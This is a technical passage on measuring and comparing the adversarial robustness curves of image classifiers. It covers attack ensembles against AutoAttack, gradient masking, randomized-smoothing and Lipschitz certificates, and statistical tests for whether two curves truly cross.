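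On the 13 models not used to build the ensembles, the average AOI was always within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the other 17. The ensembles are therefore not tailored to particular models. However, nearly all of the 30 models are adversarially trained, so a very different kind of defence might need other attacks.

### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the standard attack on RobustBench, runs APGD with two loss functions, then the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and finally Square, which doesn't use gradients. It tests one perturbation size at a time. These are robust accuracies in per cent for two of the ImageNet models at the reference sizes, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

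| Model, norm and size | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3, ℓ2, 3.0 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| I3, ℓ1, 40 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| I6, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 32.2 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.1 |

Scionis and colleagues chose I3 and I6 as the best and worst cases for their method. AutoAttack overstates I3's robustness by almost five points in ℓ2, and the ensemble overstates I6's by about one point in ℓ∞. Over the 13 held-out models, the 12,000-query ensemble lowers average accuracy at the reference size by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack does in ℓ2 and 0.6 points more in ℓ1. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack lowers it by 0.2 points more, and the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models.

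The ensembles do better on AOI, where they match or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models in ℓ∞, 12 in ℓ2 and all 13 in ℓ1. But AutoAttack doesn't produce a complete curve, so Scionis and colleagues joined its results at 10 sizes with straight lines. Where a curve drops steeply and then flattens, these lines run above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. The comparison at the reference size avoids this problem, but it favours AutoAttack because the ensembles were not tuned for any single size.

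The attacks also differ in how many queries they use. AutoAttack stops on an image once it finds an error, so it takes more queries on robust models. It used 2,204 queries per image on I3 in ℓ2, fewer than even the smallest ensemble, and 7,566 on C11, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in that norm. The ensemble's extra queries may explain part of its advantage on I3. However, AutoAttack's queries give only one point on the curve.

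An evaluator can also combine the two methods. If AutoAttack finds an error at 4/255, the image's distance is at most 4/255. The evaluator can then use 4/255 wherever the ensemble reported a larger distance. This would lower I6's measured accuracy at 4/255 to 32.2% or less.

### How unequal attack strength creates or hides crossings

In the ten-input example, B overtakes A at 4/255. Suppose an attack measures B's distances exactly but gives twice the true distance for every input to A. At 8/255, A's measured accuracy is then 0.5 and B's is 0.4, although A's true accuracy is 0.1. A seems to be ahead from radius zero until both curves reach zero accuracy, so the measured curves no longer cross.

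An attack can also create a false crossing. If it misses every error on a few inputs, the classifier's measured curve stays above zero at large perturbation sizes. A classifier whose true curve is lower everywhere may then appear more robust than the other at sizes where the other's curve has fallen to zero.

In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the number of attack steps can matter. The "budget" in the title is the number of steps, not the perturbation size. They trained a linear classifier on the features from each of 42 pretrained image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They then used ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.25 to attack the images that each classifier initially got right.

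ViT-B/16 correctly classified 60.1% of these images under a 10-step PGD attack but only 8.4% under a 200-step attack. The drop was only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, but at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders. Increasing the attack from 200 to 500 steps lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by another two points, so the 200-step result still slightly overstates its robustness.

These large differences between encoders can reverse their order. Huang and colleagues also ran a standard APGD attack and published the results for 11 encoders. Four of them are enough to show the effect, as percentages of the images that each got right before the attack:

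| Encoder | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 74.0 | 55.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | 55.5 | 28.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.8 | 38.1 |

Among the 11 encoders, eight of the 55 pairs change order, and ResNet-18 moves from ninth place to fifth. If DeiT3 ViT-B/16 is also more accurate than EfficientNet-B0 without an attack, their curves cross below 0.25, and an evaluator who stopped after 10 steps would miss the crossing.

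A fair comparison therefore requires running the attack until accuracy stops falling for both classifiers, even if one needs more steps than the other. Dong and colleagues check this with a second curve, which plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries at a fixed perturbation size. Carlini and colleagues suggest a simpler test: double the number of steps and see whether the attack finds more errors. They say that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 in ℓ∞ generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million.

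The test is worth repeating near the upper end of the range, because larger perturbations generally need more steps. An attack that takes ten steps of 1/255 from the original image can't move further than 10/255 in ℓ∞, so the measured curve would be flat beyond that for any classifier.

Long attacks on many models take a lot of computing time. Huang and colleagues needed 2.15 GPU-hours for 10 steps and 41.03 for 200, so they looked for a sign in the 10-step results that a model's accuracy would fall further with more steps. The 10-step accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the later loss (−0.006). A better sign was how much further the 10-step attack lowered the correct class's lead over its closest rival than a single large step did, relative to the drop that a linear approximation predicts. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss. With enough computing time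 to re-test 11 encoders, choosing them by this measure would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points, while choosing those with the highest 10-step accuracy would find five.

Short attacks may be especially misleading when we compare an ordinary network with an adversarially robust one. Huang and colleagues tested four robust networks, and none lost any accuracy when the attack was lengthened from 10 to 200 steps. But they used a perturbation size of 0.25, a twelfth of the usual ℓ2 size for ImageNet, and longer attacks might still lower robust networks' accuracy at larger sizes.

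Even AutoAttack is not equally strong against all models, as Scionis and colleagues' tables show for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. For the four models trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the 12,000-query ensemble and AutoAttack agree to within 0.1 points at the reference size. For the 11 models trained against ℓ∞ that have any accuracy left, the ensemble's figure is always lower, by 0.7 points on average. AutoAttack therefore slightly favours models trained against ℓ∞ in this comparison. It puts C19, trained against ℓ∞, ahead of C5, trained against ℓ2, by 71.1% to 70.3%, whereas the ensemble puts C5 ahead by 70.4% to 70.3%. This one-image lead doesn't show that C5 is more robust, but C19's lead under AutoAttack was mostly an effect of the attack.

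### Signs of a faulty measurement

Some faults are visible in the results, and Carlini and colleagues list several checks:

- The curve doesn't reach zero at large sizes. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey one. The classifier has to give this image a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of images with that label, or 10% on CIFAR-10. A higher value means that the attack failed. A curve that levels off at exactly the share of one class may be correct, however, as it is for the classifier that labels every photograph "truck".
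- The curve rises. A true robustness curve never does, so the attack must have missed errors at the larger size.
- Attacks without access to gradients find errors that gradient attacks miss. An attacker who knows the whole network should do at least as well as one who sees only its outputs. Comparing average success rates isn't enough, because the two attacks may succeed on different images.
- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack probably has a bug or an unsuitable step size.
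- Random perturbations cause errors that the attack missed. For this check, the evaluator can try a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images.

A rising curve is visible only in the raw results of a fixed-budget attack. If the evaluator skips inputs already misclassified at a smaller perturbation size, or builds the curve by sorting the distances from a minimum-norm attack, the curve can't rise, however badly the attack performs. It is therefore worth attacking all inputs again at a few large perturbation sizes without using the earlier results.

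Passing these checks doesn't prove that a curve is accurate. An attack can get stuck on a moderate share of inputs at every perturbation size and still produce a smooth curve that falls to zero.

### Defences that hide gradients

Gradient attacks need a slope to follow. Some defences remove it, often by accident, for example by rounding the input before classifying it. A small change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even if an error is close by. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a weak classifier's curve look high at every perturbation size.

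A classifier can be robust even if its gradient is zero almost everywhere. On the distribution that Nakkiran proposed, for example, the classifier that rounds each feature to −1 or +1 has such a gradient but withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. A gradient attack would correctly find no errors below that size, but it would also find none for a fragile classifier that used the same kind of rounding.

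All the attacks in the 2026 ensembles rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore misjudges defences that hide gradients or have parts without usable gradients. If only one of two classifiers has such a defence, its measured curve may be far too high while the other's is nearly right, and any crossing could be an artefact. AutoAttack offers some protection because it includes Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients.

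Carlini and colleagues describe several ways to attack such a defence. If a step such as denoising barely changes the input, the attacker can keep it when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Attackers can also craft perturbations on a similar undefended network and try them on the defended one. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from a perturbation that already causes an error and gradually shrinks it, so it returns a distance that the evaluator can use alongside those from the gradient attacks. It often finds distances about as small as the best gradient attacks, but with many more queries. Attacks without gradients sometimes need more than 100,000 queries per image, so an evaluator may only be able to run them on a sample of images. If they succeed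 on any sampled images where the gradient attacks failed, the rest of the measured curve is probably too high as well.

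## Measuring the curve with certificates

Certificates bound a robustness curve from below, while attacks bound it from above. Each certificate proves that no perturbation smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, changes the classifier's label for one input. If that label is correct, the input's minimal adversarial distance is at least the certified radius.

To draw a certified accuracy curve, the evaluator computes a certified radius for every test input. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or for which the certification method finds no proof, count as failures at every perturbation size. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of all test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius above ε.

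*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact from conservative certification. An exact method always decides whether a successful perturbation exists, but in 2019 no such method worked on networks with many more than 100,000 activations. A conservative method sometimes fails to prove that a safe input is safe, so an uncertified input is not necessarily vulnerable. All the methods below are conservative.

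### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new one that is easier to certify. The smoothed classifier's label for an image is the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has changed every value in the image. If pA is the probability of that label, then according to a theorem by Cohen and colleagues, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

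$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, and pA has to be above one half.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among base classifiers with the same pA, this shift most reduces the probability of the original label when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. The probability then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below R. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, for example, a perturbation of size 0.2 can lower the probability to 0.68 at worst, and lowering it to 0.5 requires a perturbation of size 0.32. If we know only pA about f, we can't prove a radius larger than R.

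For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image with f and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify N = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula in place of pA. Otherwise, abstain.

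On a test set of 10,000 images, at most ten certificates will be wrong on average, too few to matter for most comparisons. Computing time is a bigger limitation. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, so Cohen and colleagues certified only 500.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all N copies get the same label, the lower limit for pA is only 0.001^(1/N), or about 0.99993 for N = 100,000. The certified radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, and every certified curve drops to zero at or before that radius. Ten times as many samples would raise this ceiling only to about 4.3σ. The drop can be misleading. If a smoothed classifier labels every photograph "truck", its true curve on CIFAR-10 is flat at 10%, but with σ = 0.25 its certified curve falls to zero at 0.95.

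### Why curves for different noise levels cross

More noise has two opposite effects on the certified radius. It multiplies Φ⁻¹(pA) by a larger σ, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers pA. Which effect is stronger depends on the image. Suppose that we know pA exactly for two images at two noise levels, and that the most likely label is always correct:

| Noise level | First image | Second image |
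|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | pA = 0.90, radius 0.32 | pA = 0.99, radius 0.58 |
| σ = 1 | pA = 0.45, no certificate | pA = 0.80, radius 0.84 |

At radius 0.3, certified accuracy is 100% for the low-noise classifier and 50% for the high-noise one. At radius 0.7, it is 0% for the low-noise classifier and still 50% for the high-noise one.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. These are their certified accuracies in per cent by ℓ2 radius, and the column for radius 0 is ordinary accuracy:

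| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

All six pairs of curves cross. The crossing between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50 happens well below the lower ceiling of 0.95, so it comes from the classifiers' results on noisy images. Others may come only from the ceiling. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.50 leads the one with σ = 1.00 by 29% to 26% at radius 1.5, but has no certified accuracy at 2.0, just beyond its ceiling of 1.9. With a million samples per image the ceiling would be about 2.2, and the classifier with σ = 0.50 might still be ahead at 2.0. (A summary table in the paper credits σ = 0.50 with 19% at radius 2.0. This must be a slip, since the radius is above the ceiling, and the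 full results give that figure for σ = 1.00.)

The result can also depend on which version of the radius formula the evaluator uses. The simple one assumes that every noisy copy without the top label gets the same rival label. If the evaluator also has an upper limit pB for the runner-up's probability, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))/2. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this version can certify an image even when pA is below one half. In the two-image example, suppose no rival label has a probability above 0.20 for the first image at σ = 1. Its radius is then 0.36 instead of zero, and the high-noise classifier dominates. Cohen and colleagues chose the simple version because one rival usually receives most of the remaining probability. Estimating several probabilities at once also requires wider safety margins,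 which Delattre and colleagues reduce by grouping the unlikely classes.

### Newer training methods

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with Gaussian noise. Later methods have raised certified accuracy at large radii, but often lowered it at small ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared several of them on CIFAR-10. One is CAT-RS, which treats easy and hard images differently during training. These are certified accuracies in per cent:

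| σ | Training | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 81.3 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | 76.3 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 68.7 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 51.5 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 43.2 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 |

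At each noise level, the CAT-RS curve starts below the Gaussian one and crosses it by radius 0.5, so the curves of two smoothed classifiers can also cross when both use the same σ. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how the methods change pA. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.76. The newer methods push pA towards 1 on easy images and neglect some hard ones, which then have no certificate at any radius.

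CAT-RS also makes the ceiling more important. With Gaussian training, σ = 0.50 has overtaken σ = 0.25 by radius 0.75, but with CAT-RS, σ = 0.25 is still ahead at that radius, by 48.2% to 44.6%. It then falls to zero by radius 0.95, and much of that drop is probably due to the number of samples.

The curves of two training methods do not always cross. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS and Gaussian training both score 43.6% at radius 0, and CAT-RS scores higher at every larger radius in the table. But Sun and colleagues list ten smoothing papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results so far, and seven of them made that claim without an improvement at every radius. Those seven relied on the average certified radius, which summarizes the curve as a single number.

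### Choosing the noise level

A developer normally has to choose σ before deployment, without knowing how large an attacker's perturbations will be. The choice also affects how the base classifier is trained, because Cohen and colleagues found lower certified accuracy when the training noise differed from the noise in use. When the curves for two noise levels cross, the developer therefore has to give up some certified accuracy at either small or large radii.

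Published results can hide this choice. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across all noise levels at each radius. This compares training methods fairly if the developer will know the relevant radius in advance, but the reported values don't form the curve of any one classifier. In the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, the reported values would fall from 83% at radius 0 to 14% at radius 1.5, but the classifier with 83% has a certified accuracy of 0% from radius 0.5 onwards.

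The noise level σ can vary from image to image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant within the certified radius around each image. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the label, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. An attacker with a budget below that radius can't change σ or the label. The choice of σ depends only on the image, so the system has a single robustness curve, unlike Hou and Liu's network, which needs the perturbation size as an input. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary σ. Predictions take about 60% more computing time than with ordinary smoothing. Varying σ in this way reduces the accuracy lost through the choice of σ, but two systems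 of this kind can still have crossing curves.

### Deterministic certificates

Other methods derive a certificate from the network's weights, without sampling. One uses the Lipschitz constant K, the largest change in the network's score s(x) per unit of ℓ2 change in the input x. If the sign of s(x) decides between two classes, no perturbation smaller than |s(x)|/K can change the label.

A good upper bound for K is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers is quick but can give a bound that is far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is a quarter of what it could be. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids such loose bounds by building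 networks largely from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. Its networks have up to two billion parameters, and on ImageNet they improve certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type.

Wong and colleagues train a network to have a low provable error at a chosen perturbation size. Each size produces a different network with its own certified curve, much as each σ does in smoothing. But the perturbation size used in training doesn't cap the certified radius, and the network doesn't use it when making predictions. After training, the evaluator can search for the largest radius that the method can prove for each image. The proofs don't use sampling, so the number of samples doesn't limit the radius and there is no 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

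Cohen and colleagues compared three such networks for CIFAR-10 with a smoothed classifier of the same small architecture. Smoothing gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii, so certified curves can cross between methods too. They attribute smoothing's advantage to the other method's heavy constraints on a network's weights. The three training sizes were 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51 for images whose values had been divided by 0.225, or about 0.035, 0.14 and 0.56 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Overlooking this difference in scale would overstate the certified radii more than fourfold.

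### What can be compared

A classifier's true curve lies between its certified curve and its attack curve. With smoothing, it is easy to attack the base classifier by mistake, which matters because the smoothed classifier can give different labels. Suppose that inputs lie on a line and the base classifier outputs −1 between −0.61 and 0.61 and 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1, more than half of the noisy copies fall outside this strip even for an input at its centre, so the smoothed classifier always outputs 1. No perturbation can change its output, but the certified radius at the centre is only about 0.1.

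In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) show that smoothing can shrink the region a classifier assigns to a class until the class disappears. When they smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, using σ = 0.5, more than three-quarters of the classes had zero accuracy. Training with noise helps, but at σ = 1 their smoothed classifier still recognised only 22% of cats, compared with 68% of ships. An attack on the base network therefore provides little information about the smoothed classifier's curve, so the attacker has to target the smoothed classifier itself.

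The bracket also depends on how the evaluator counts abstentions. The theorem applies to an ideal smoothed classifier that always returns the most likely label. A deployed one estimates that label from a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can often force it to abstain with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius. If abstentions count as errors, the deployed classifier's attack curve can fall below the certified curve.

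Two classifiers' certified curves are comparable as guarantees if they use the same norm, image scale, number of samples and error rate. But a crossing doesn't prove that the true curves cross, because one certificate may be looser than the other. Delattre and colleagues attribute part of the looseness of smoothing certificates to overly conservative confidence limits, and part to the standard formula, which doesn't account for how smooth the base network is.

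Comparing one classifier's certified curve with another's attack curve to rank them is a more serious mistake. At an ℓ2 size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the smoothed CAT-RS classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 58.8%, and the adversarially trained C5 has a robust accuracy of 70.4% under the strongest ensemble of Scionis and colleagues. These figures don't show that C5 is more robust, because the CAT-RS classifier's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 58.8% and its ordinary accuracy of 76.3%, while C5's may be anything up to 70.4%, apart from sampling error. Such a comparison is conclusive only if the certified accuracy is the higher of the two.

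## Checking that a crossing is real

Two measured curves can cross even though the true ones don't. The test images may happen to favor one classifier at small perturbation sizes and the other at large ones, or the attack may have missed more errors on one classifier than the other. If the comparison is meant to show which training method is better, retraining both networks might also change the order. These possibilities need separate checks, because testing on more images doesn't make the attack stronger, and a stronger attack doesn't show how much a method varies between training runs.

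### Counting disagreements at one size

Even if two classifiers were equally robust at every perturbation size, their measured curves would probably cross, perhaps several times, because the measured difference between them would vary around zero on a finite set of images. A crossing between two close curves is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers' true robustness curves cross.

Since both classifiers normally face the same images, an evaluator can compare them image by image. McNemar's test does this at a single size and uses only the images on which the classifiers disagree. Let b be the number of images that only A gets right under attack, and c the number that only B gets right. If the two are equally robust at that size, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and

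$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. When there are few disagreements, the evaluator can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In the ten-input example, the largest lead is four inputs, and even four disagreements that all favour B give a p-value of 0.125.

Suppose A gets 550 of 1,000 images right and B gets 520. If A alone is right on 60 images and B alone on 30, then z is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.002. If A alone is right on 260 and B alone on 230, both accuracies are unchanged, but z is only 1.4 and the p-value is about 0.19. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a z of 1.3 in both cases, which would miss the clear difference in the first.

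Papers rarely publish b and c, but the two accuracies limit how many disagreements there can be. The number of images on which exactly one classifier is right can't exceed n times the smaller of pA + pB and 2 − pA − pB. This gives the smallest possible z for some of the pairs that Scionis and colleagues tested on 1,000 images each:

| Classifiers | Norm and size | Robust accuracy (%) | Lead in images | Smallest possible z |
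|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 and I9 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 54.1 and 54.0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| I3 and I10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 54.1 and 53.1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| I3 and I1 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 54.1 and 45.3 | 88 | 2.8 |
| C19 and C9 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.3 and 58.9 | 114 | 4.3 |

I3's lead over I1 and C19's lead over C9 are significant regardless of how the images overlap. I3's lead over I10 would be significant only if the two networks disagreed on at most 20 of the 1,000 images, which is unlikely. I3 leads I9 by one image, so the exact p-value is 1 however many images they disagree on, and the data don't support ranking I3 above I9 at this size.

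Two of the five small networks that Risse and colleagues compared are a closer case. At 8/255, adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 8% and MMR-UNIV 9% on the full test set of 10,000 images. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the results as separate samples. However, both figures are rounded, so the real gap could be anything from zero to two points. This is also one of 30 comparisons in the table (ten pairs at three perturbation sizes), and a comparison picked out of 30 needs a gap of about 3.1 standard errors to be significant. So although adversarial training is clearly ahead at 1/255, by 62% to 46%, these results don't establish that MMR-UNIV overtakes it by 8/255.

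An evaluator needs about 7.8q/g² images to detect a lead of g with 80% probability, where q is the share of images on which the classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the images, detecting a lead of one percentage point takes about 7,800 images. With 1,000 images, the smallest lead the evaluator could detect with the same probability is about 2.8 points.

To show that the curves cross, an evaluator needs two tests, one at a perturbation size where A should be more robust and one at a size where B should be. If the evaluator fixes both sizes and the expected order in advance, each test can use the usual 5% significance level. The evaluator claims a crossing only if both tests succeed, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5%.

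### Testing a whole curve

These error rates no longer hold if the evaluator looks at the curves and then tests at the size with the widest gap. The problem can be serious. Goldman and Kaplan (2017) show in *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* that someone who runs a separate 5% test at many points of two identical distributions may find at least one false difference 30% of the time.

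One remedy is a band that covers the whole curve. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that a measured curve is off by more than t at any size is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

which is ±4.3 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1.4 for 10,000. The band allows for the choice of images only, not for errors that the attack missed.

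Checking whether two such bands overlap is a crude way to compare classifiers, because with 1,000 images the curves must be 8.6 points apart before the bands separate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two measured distributions, requires a gap of about 6.1 points for two separate samples of 1,000 images and 1.9 points for samples of 10,000. Goldman and Kaplan prove that an evaluator can declare a difference at every point where the gap exceeds this threshold, with at most a 5% chance of making any false declaration.

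Their proof assumes independent samples, so the test doesn't take advantage of the shared images. The test is also weak in the tails. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that all values lie between 0 and 1, and the test doesn't reject it at the 10% level even though 500 of 200,000 observations exceed a million. Robustness curves have the same problem at large perturbation sizes, because the gap between two classifiers can't reach a threshold of six points when both have less than 5% of the images left.

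A paired bootstrap deals with both problems:

1. For each image, store the distance under A and the distance under B.
2. Calculate the difference curve, which is A's robust accuracy minus B's at each size.
3. Draw n images at random with replacement, keep each image's two distances together, and recalculate the difference curve. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. At each size, calculate the standard deviation of the redrawn differences.
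5. For each redrawn curve, find its largest deviation from the original over the chosen range, measured in these standard deviations. Take the value that 95% of the redrawn curves stay below.
6. Multiply the standard deviation at each size by this value to get the band's half-width.

*Almost Dominance* (2023) likewise redraws whole pairs when its data are matched. Step 5 follows a procedure in *Nonparametric Marginal Analysis of Recurrent Events Data under Competing Risks* (2017), a medical statistics paper that fixes the interval in advance. The resulting band is wider where the classifiers disagree more often. It is unreliable at sizes where they disagree on only a few images. The exact version of McNemar's test is safer at those sizes, with a stricter significance level to account for the number of sizes tested.

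### How precisely the data locate a crossing

The standard error of a crossing point is roughly the standard error of the difference between the two curves at that point, divided by the slope of the difference there. If the curves are nearly parallel where they cross, the crossing point can be very uncertain even when the accuracy estimates are quite precise.

Ding and colleagues trained one network at 8/255 and another at 16/255. The first leads by 0.4 points at 8/255 and trails by 7.0 points at 12/255, so linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 8.2/255. Near the crossing, the lead shrinks by about two points for each 1/255. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the lead is at most about 0.7 points if the two networks tend to fail on the same images, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.7/255 for the crossing. With 1,000 images, the interval would be about ±2.2/255, from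 6/255 to 10.4/255.

The bootstrap can estimate this interval directly from the sizes at which the redrawn difference curves change sign. But a single interval is misleading if some redrawn curves never change sign or change sign several times. It is safer to report every size at which the band around the difference curve includes zero. If the band is valid over the whole range, this set contains all the true crossings with 95% probability.

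### Tests from survival analysis

Medical statisticians have the same problem when one treatment keeps more patients alive at first and the other keeps more alive later. Their standard tool, the log-rank test, compares the number of deaths in each group with the number expected if the treatments were equal, and adds up the differences over time. When the curves cross, early and late differences can cancel out. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in which 70% of studies with crossing curves still used the log-rank test.

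Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Which test for crossing survival curves?*, applied eleven tests to 18 cancer trials with crossing curves. The log-rank test was not significant in any of the trials, while at least one other test was significant in nine. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the tests, because only trials with a non-significant log-rank result were selected, and running ten other tests raises the chance that at least one is significant. Still, one of the ten, which combines several weightings of early and late deaths, was significant in eight trials.

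Tests based on the area under the curve have a similar weakness. *A Nonparametric Statistical Method for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (2021) notes that these tests can lose power because the differences before and after the crossing offset each other. In the ten-input example, the areas up to 7/255 are almost equal, at 4.2 for A and 4.1 for B, although A leads by 0.3 at 1/255 and trails by 0.4 at 7/255.

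Some newer methods examine the early and late parts of the curves separately. In *Detecting Early and Late Divergences in Survival Curves Using Nonparametric Effect Measures*, Langthaler, Ma and Beck (2026) calculate the probability that a patient from one group outlives a patient from the other, and a second number that compares this ordering before and after one group's median survival time. They illustrate why this is needed with a trial of radiation therapy for brain metastases, where the log-rank p-value was 0.89 although the curves seemed to change order. But they warn that an unusual value of the second number doesn't by itself imply a crossing.

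Most of these tests can show that two curves differ, but the curves would also differ if one dominated the other. To show that one dominates, a test has to start by assuming that neither does. Davidson and Duclos take this approach in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, where rejecting the assumption leaves only dominance. For robustness curves, A's lead has to be significant at every perturbation size in a range chosen beforehand. The range has to be restricted because all curves eventually reach zero, where no lead can be significant.

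In the medical literature, Dormuth and colleagues advise against testing whether the standard assumptions hold and then choosing the main test based on the result, since the extra test adds another chance of error. *Crossing survival curves*, a review of alternatives to the log-rank test, calls the choice of where to split an analysis problematic. If an evaluator splits the range at the observed crossing and tests each side, that choice of split makes both classifiers' leads look as large as possible.

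Robustness data are in one respect easier to analyse than medical data. The evaluator can test both classifiers on every image and attack each image over the whole range of perturbation sizes, whereas a patient can receive only one of two treatments and may leave the study early.

### What attacks and certificates can prove

Attacks give upper bounds on a robustness curve and certificates give lower bounds, so A is provably more robust than B at a given perturbation size only if A's certified accuracy exceeds B's accuracy under attack. Proving that the curves cross requires showing this at one size and the reverse at another. At size zero, robustness is just ordinary accuracy, which can be measured directly, so if A is more accurate on unperturbed images, it is enough to prove that B is more robust at some larger size.

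Figures from earlier sections are enough for one such proof. In Hou and Liu's tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 got 95.1% of unperturbed images right, but only 8.9% under an ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255. Such a perturbation has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.44, so the network's robust accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 0.5 is at most 8.9%. The smoothed CAT-RS classifier with σ = 0.25 gets 76.3% of unperturbed images right and has a certified accuracy of 58.8% at 0.5. The ordinary network is therefore ahead by 18.8 points at zero and behind by at least 49.9 points at 0.5. Both gaps are far too large to be due to sampling error, and a stronger attack on the ordinary network could only widen the second.

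Useful certificates are seldom available when both classifiers are adversarially trained networks. Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verification, an exact form of certification, to obtain distributions of minimal distances, but it took so much computation for some CIFAR and traffic-sign networks that it limited the precision of their results.

Without certificates, the evaluator can still work out how wrong the attack would have to be. Errors that it missed on the trailing classifier only make the true lead larger. Only errors that it missed on the leader can reverse the order:

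$$\text{true lead} \ge \text{measured lead} - \text{share of errors missed on the leader}$$

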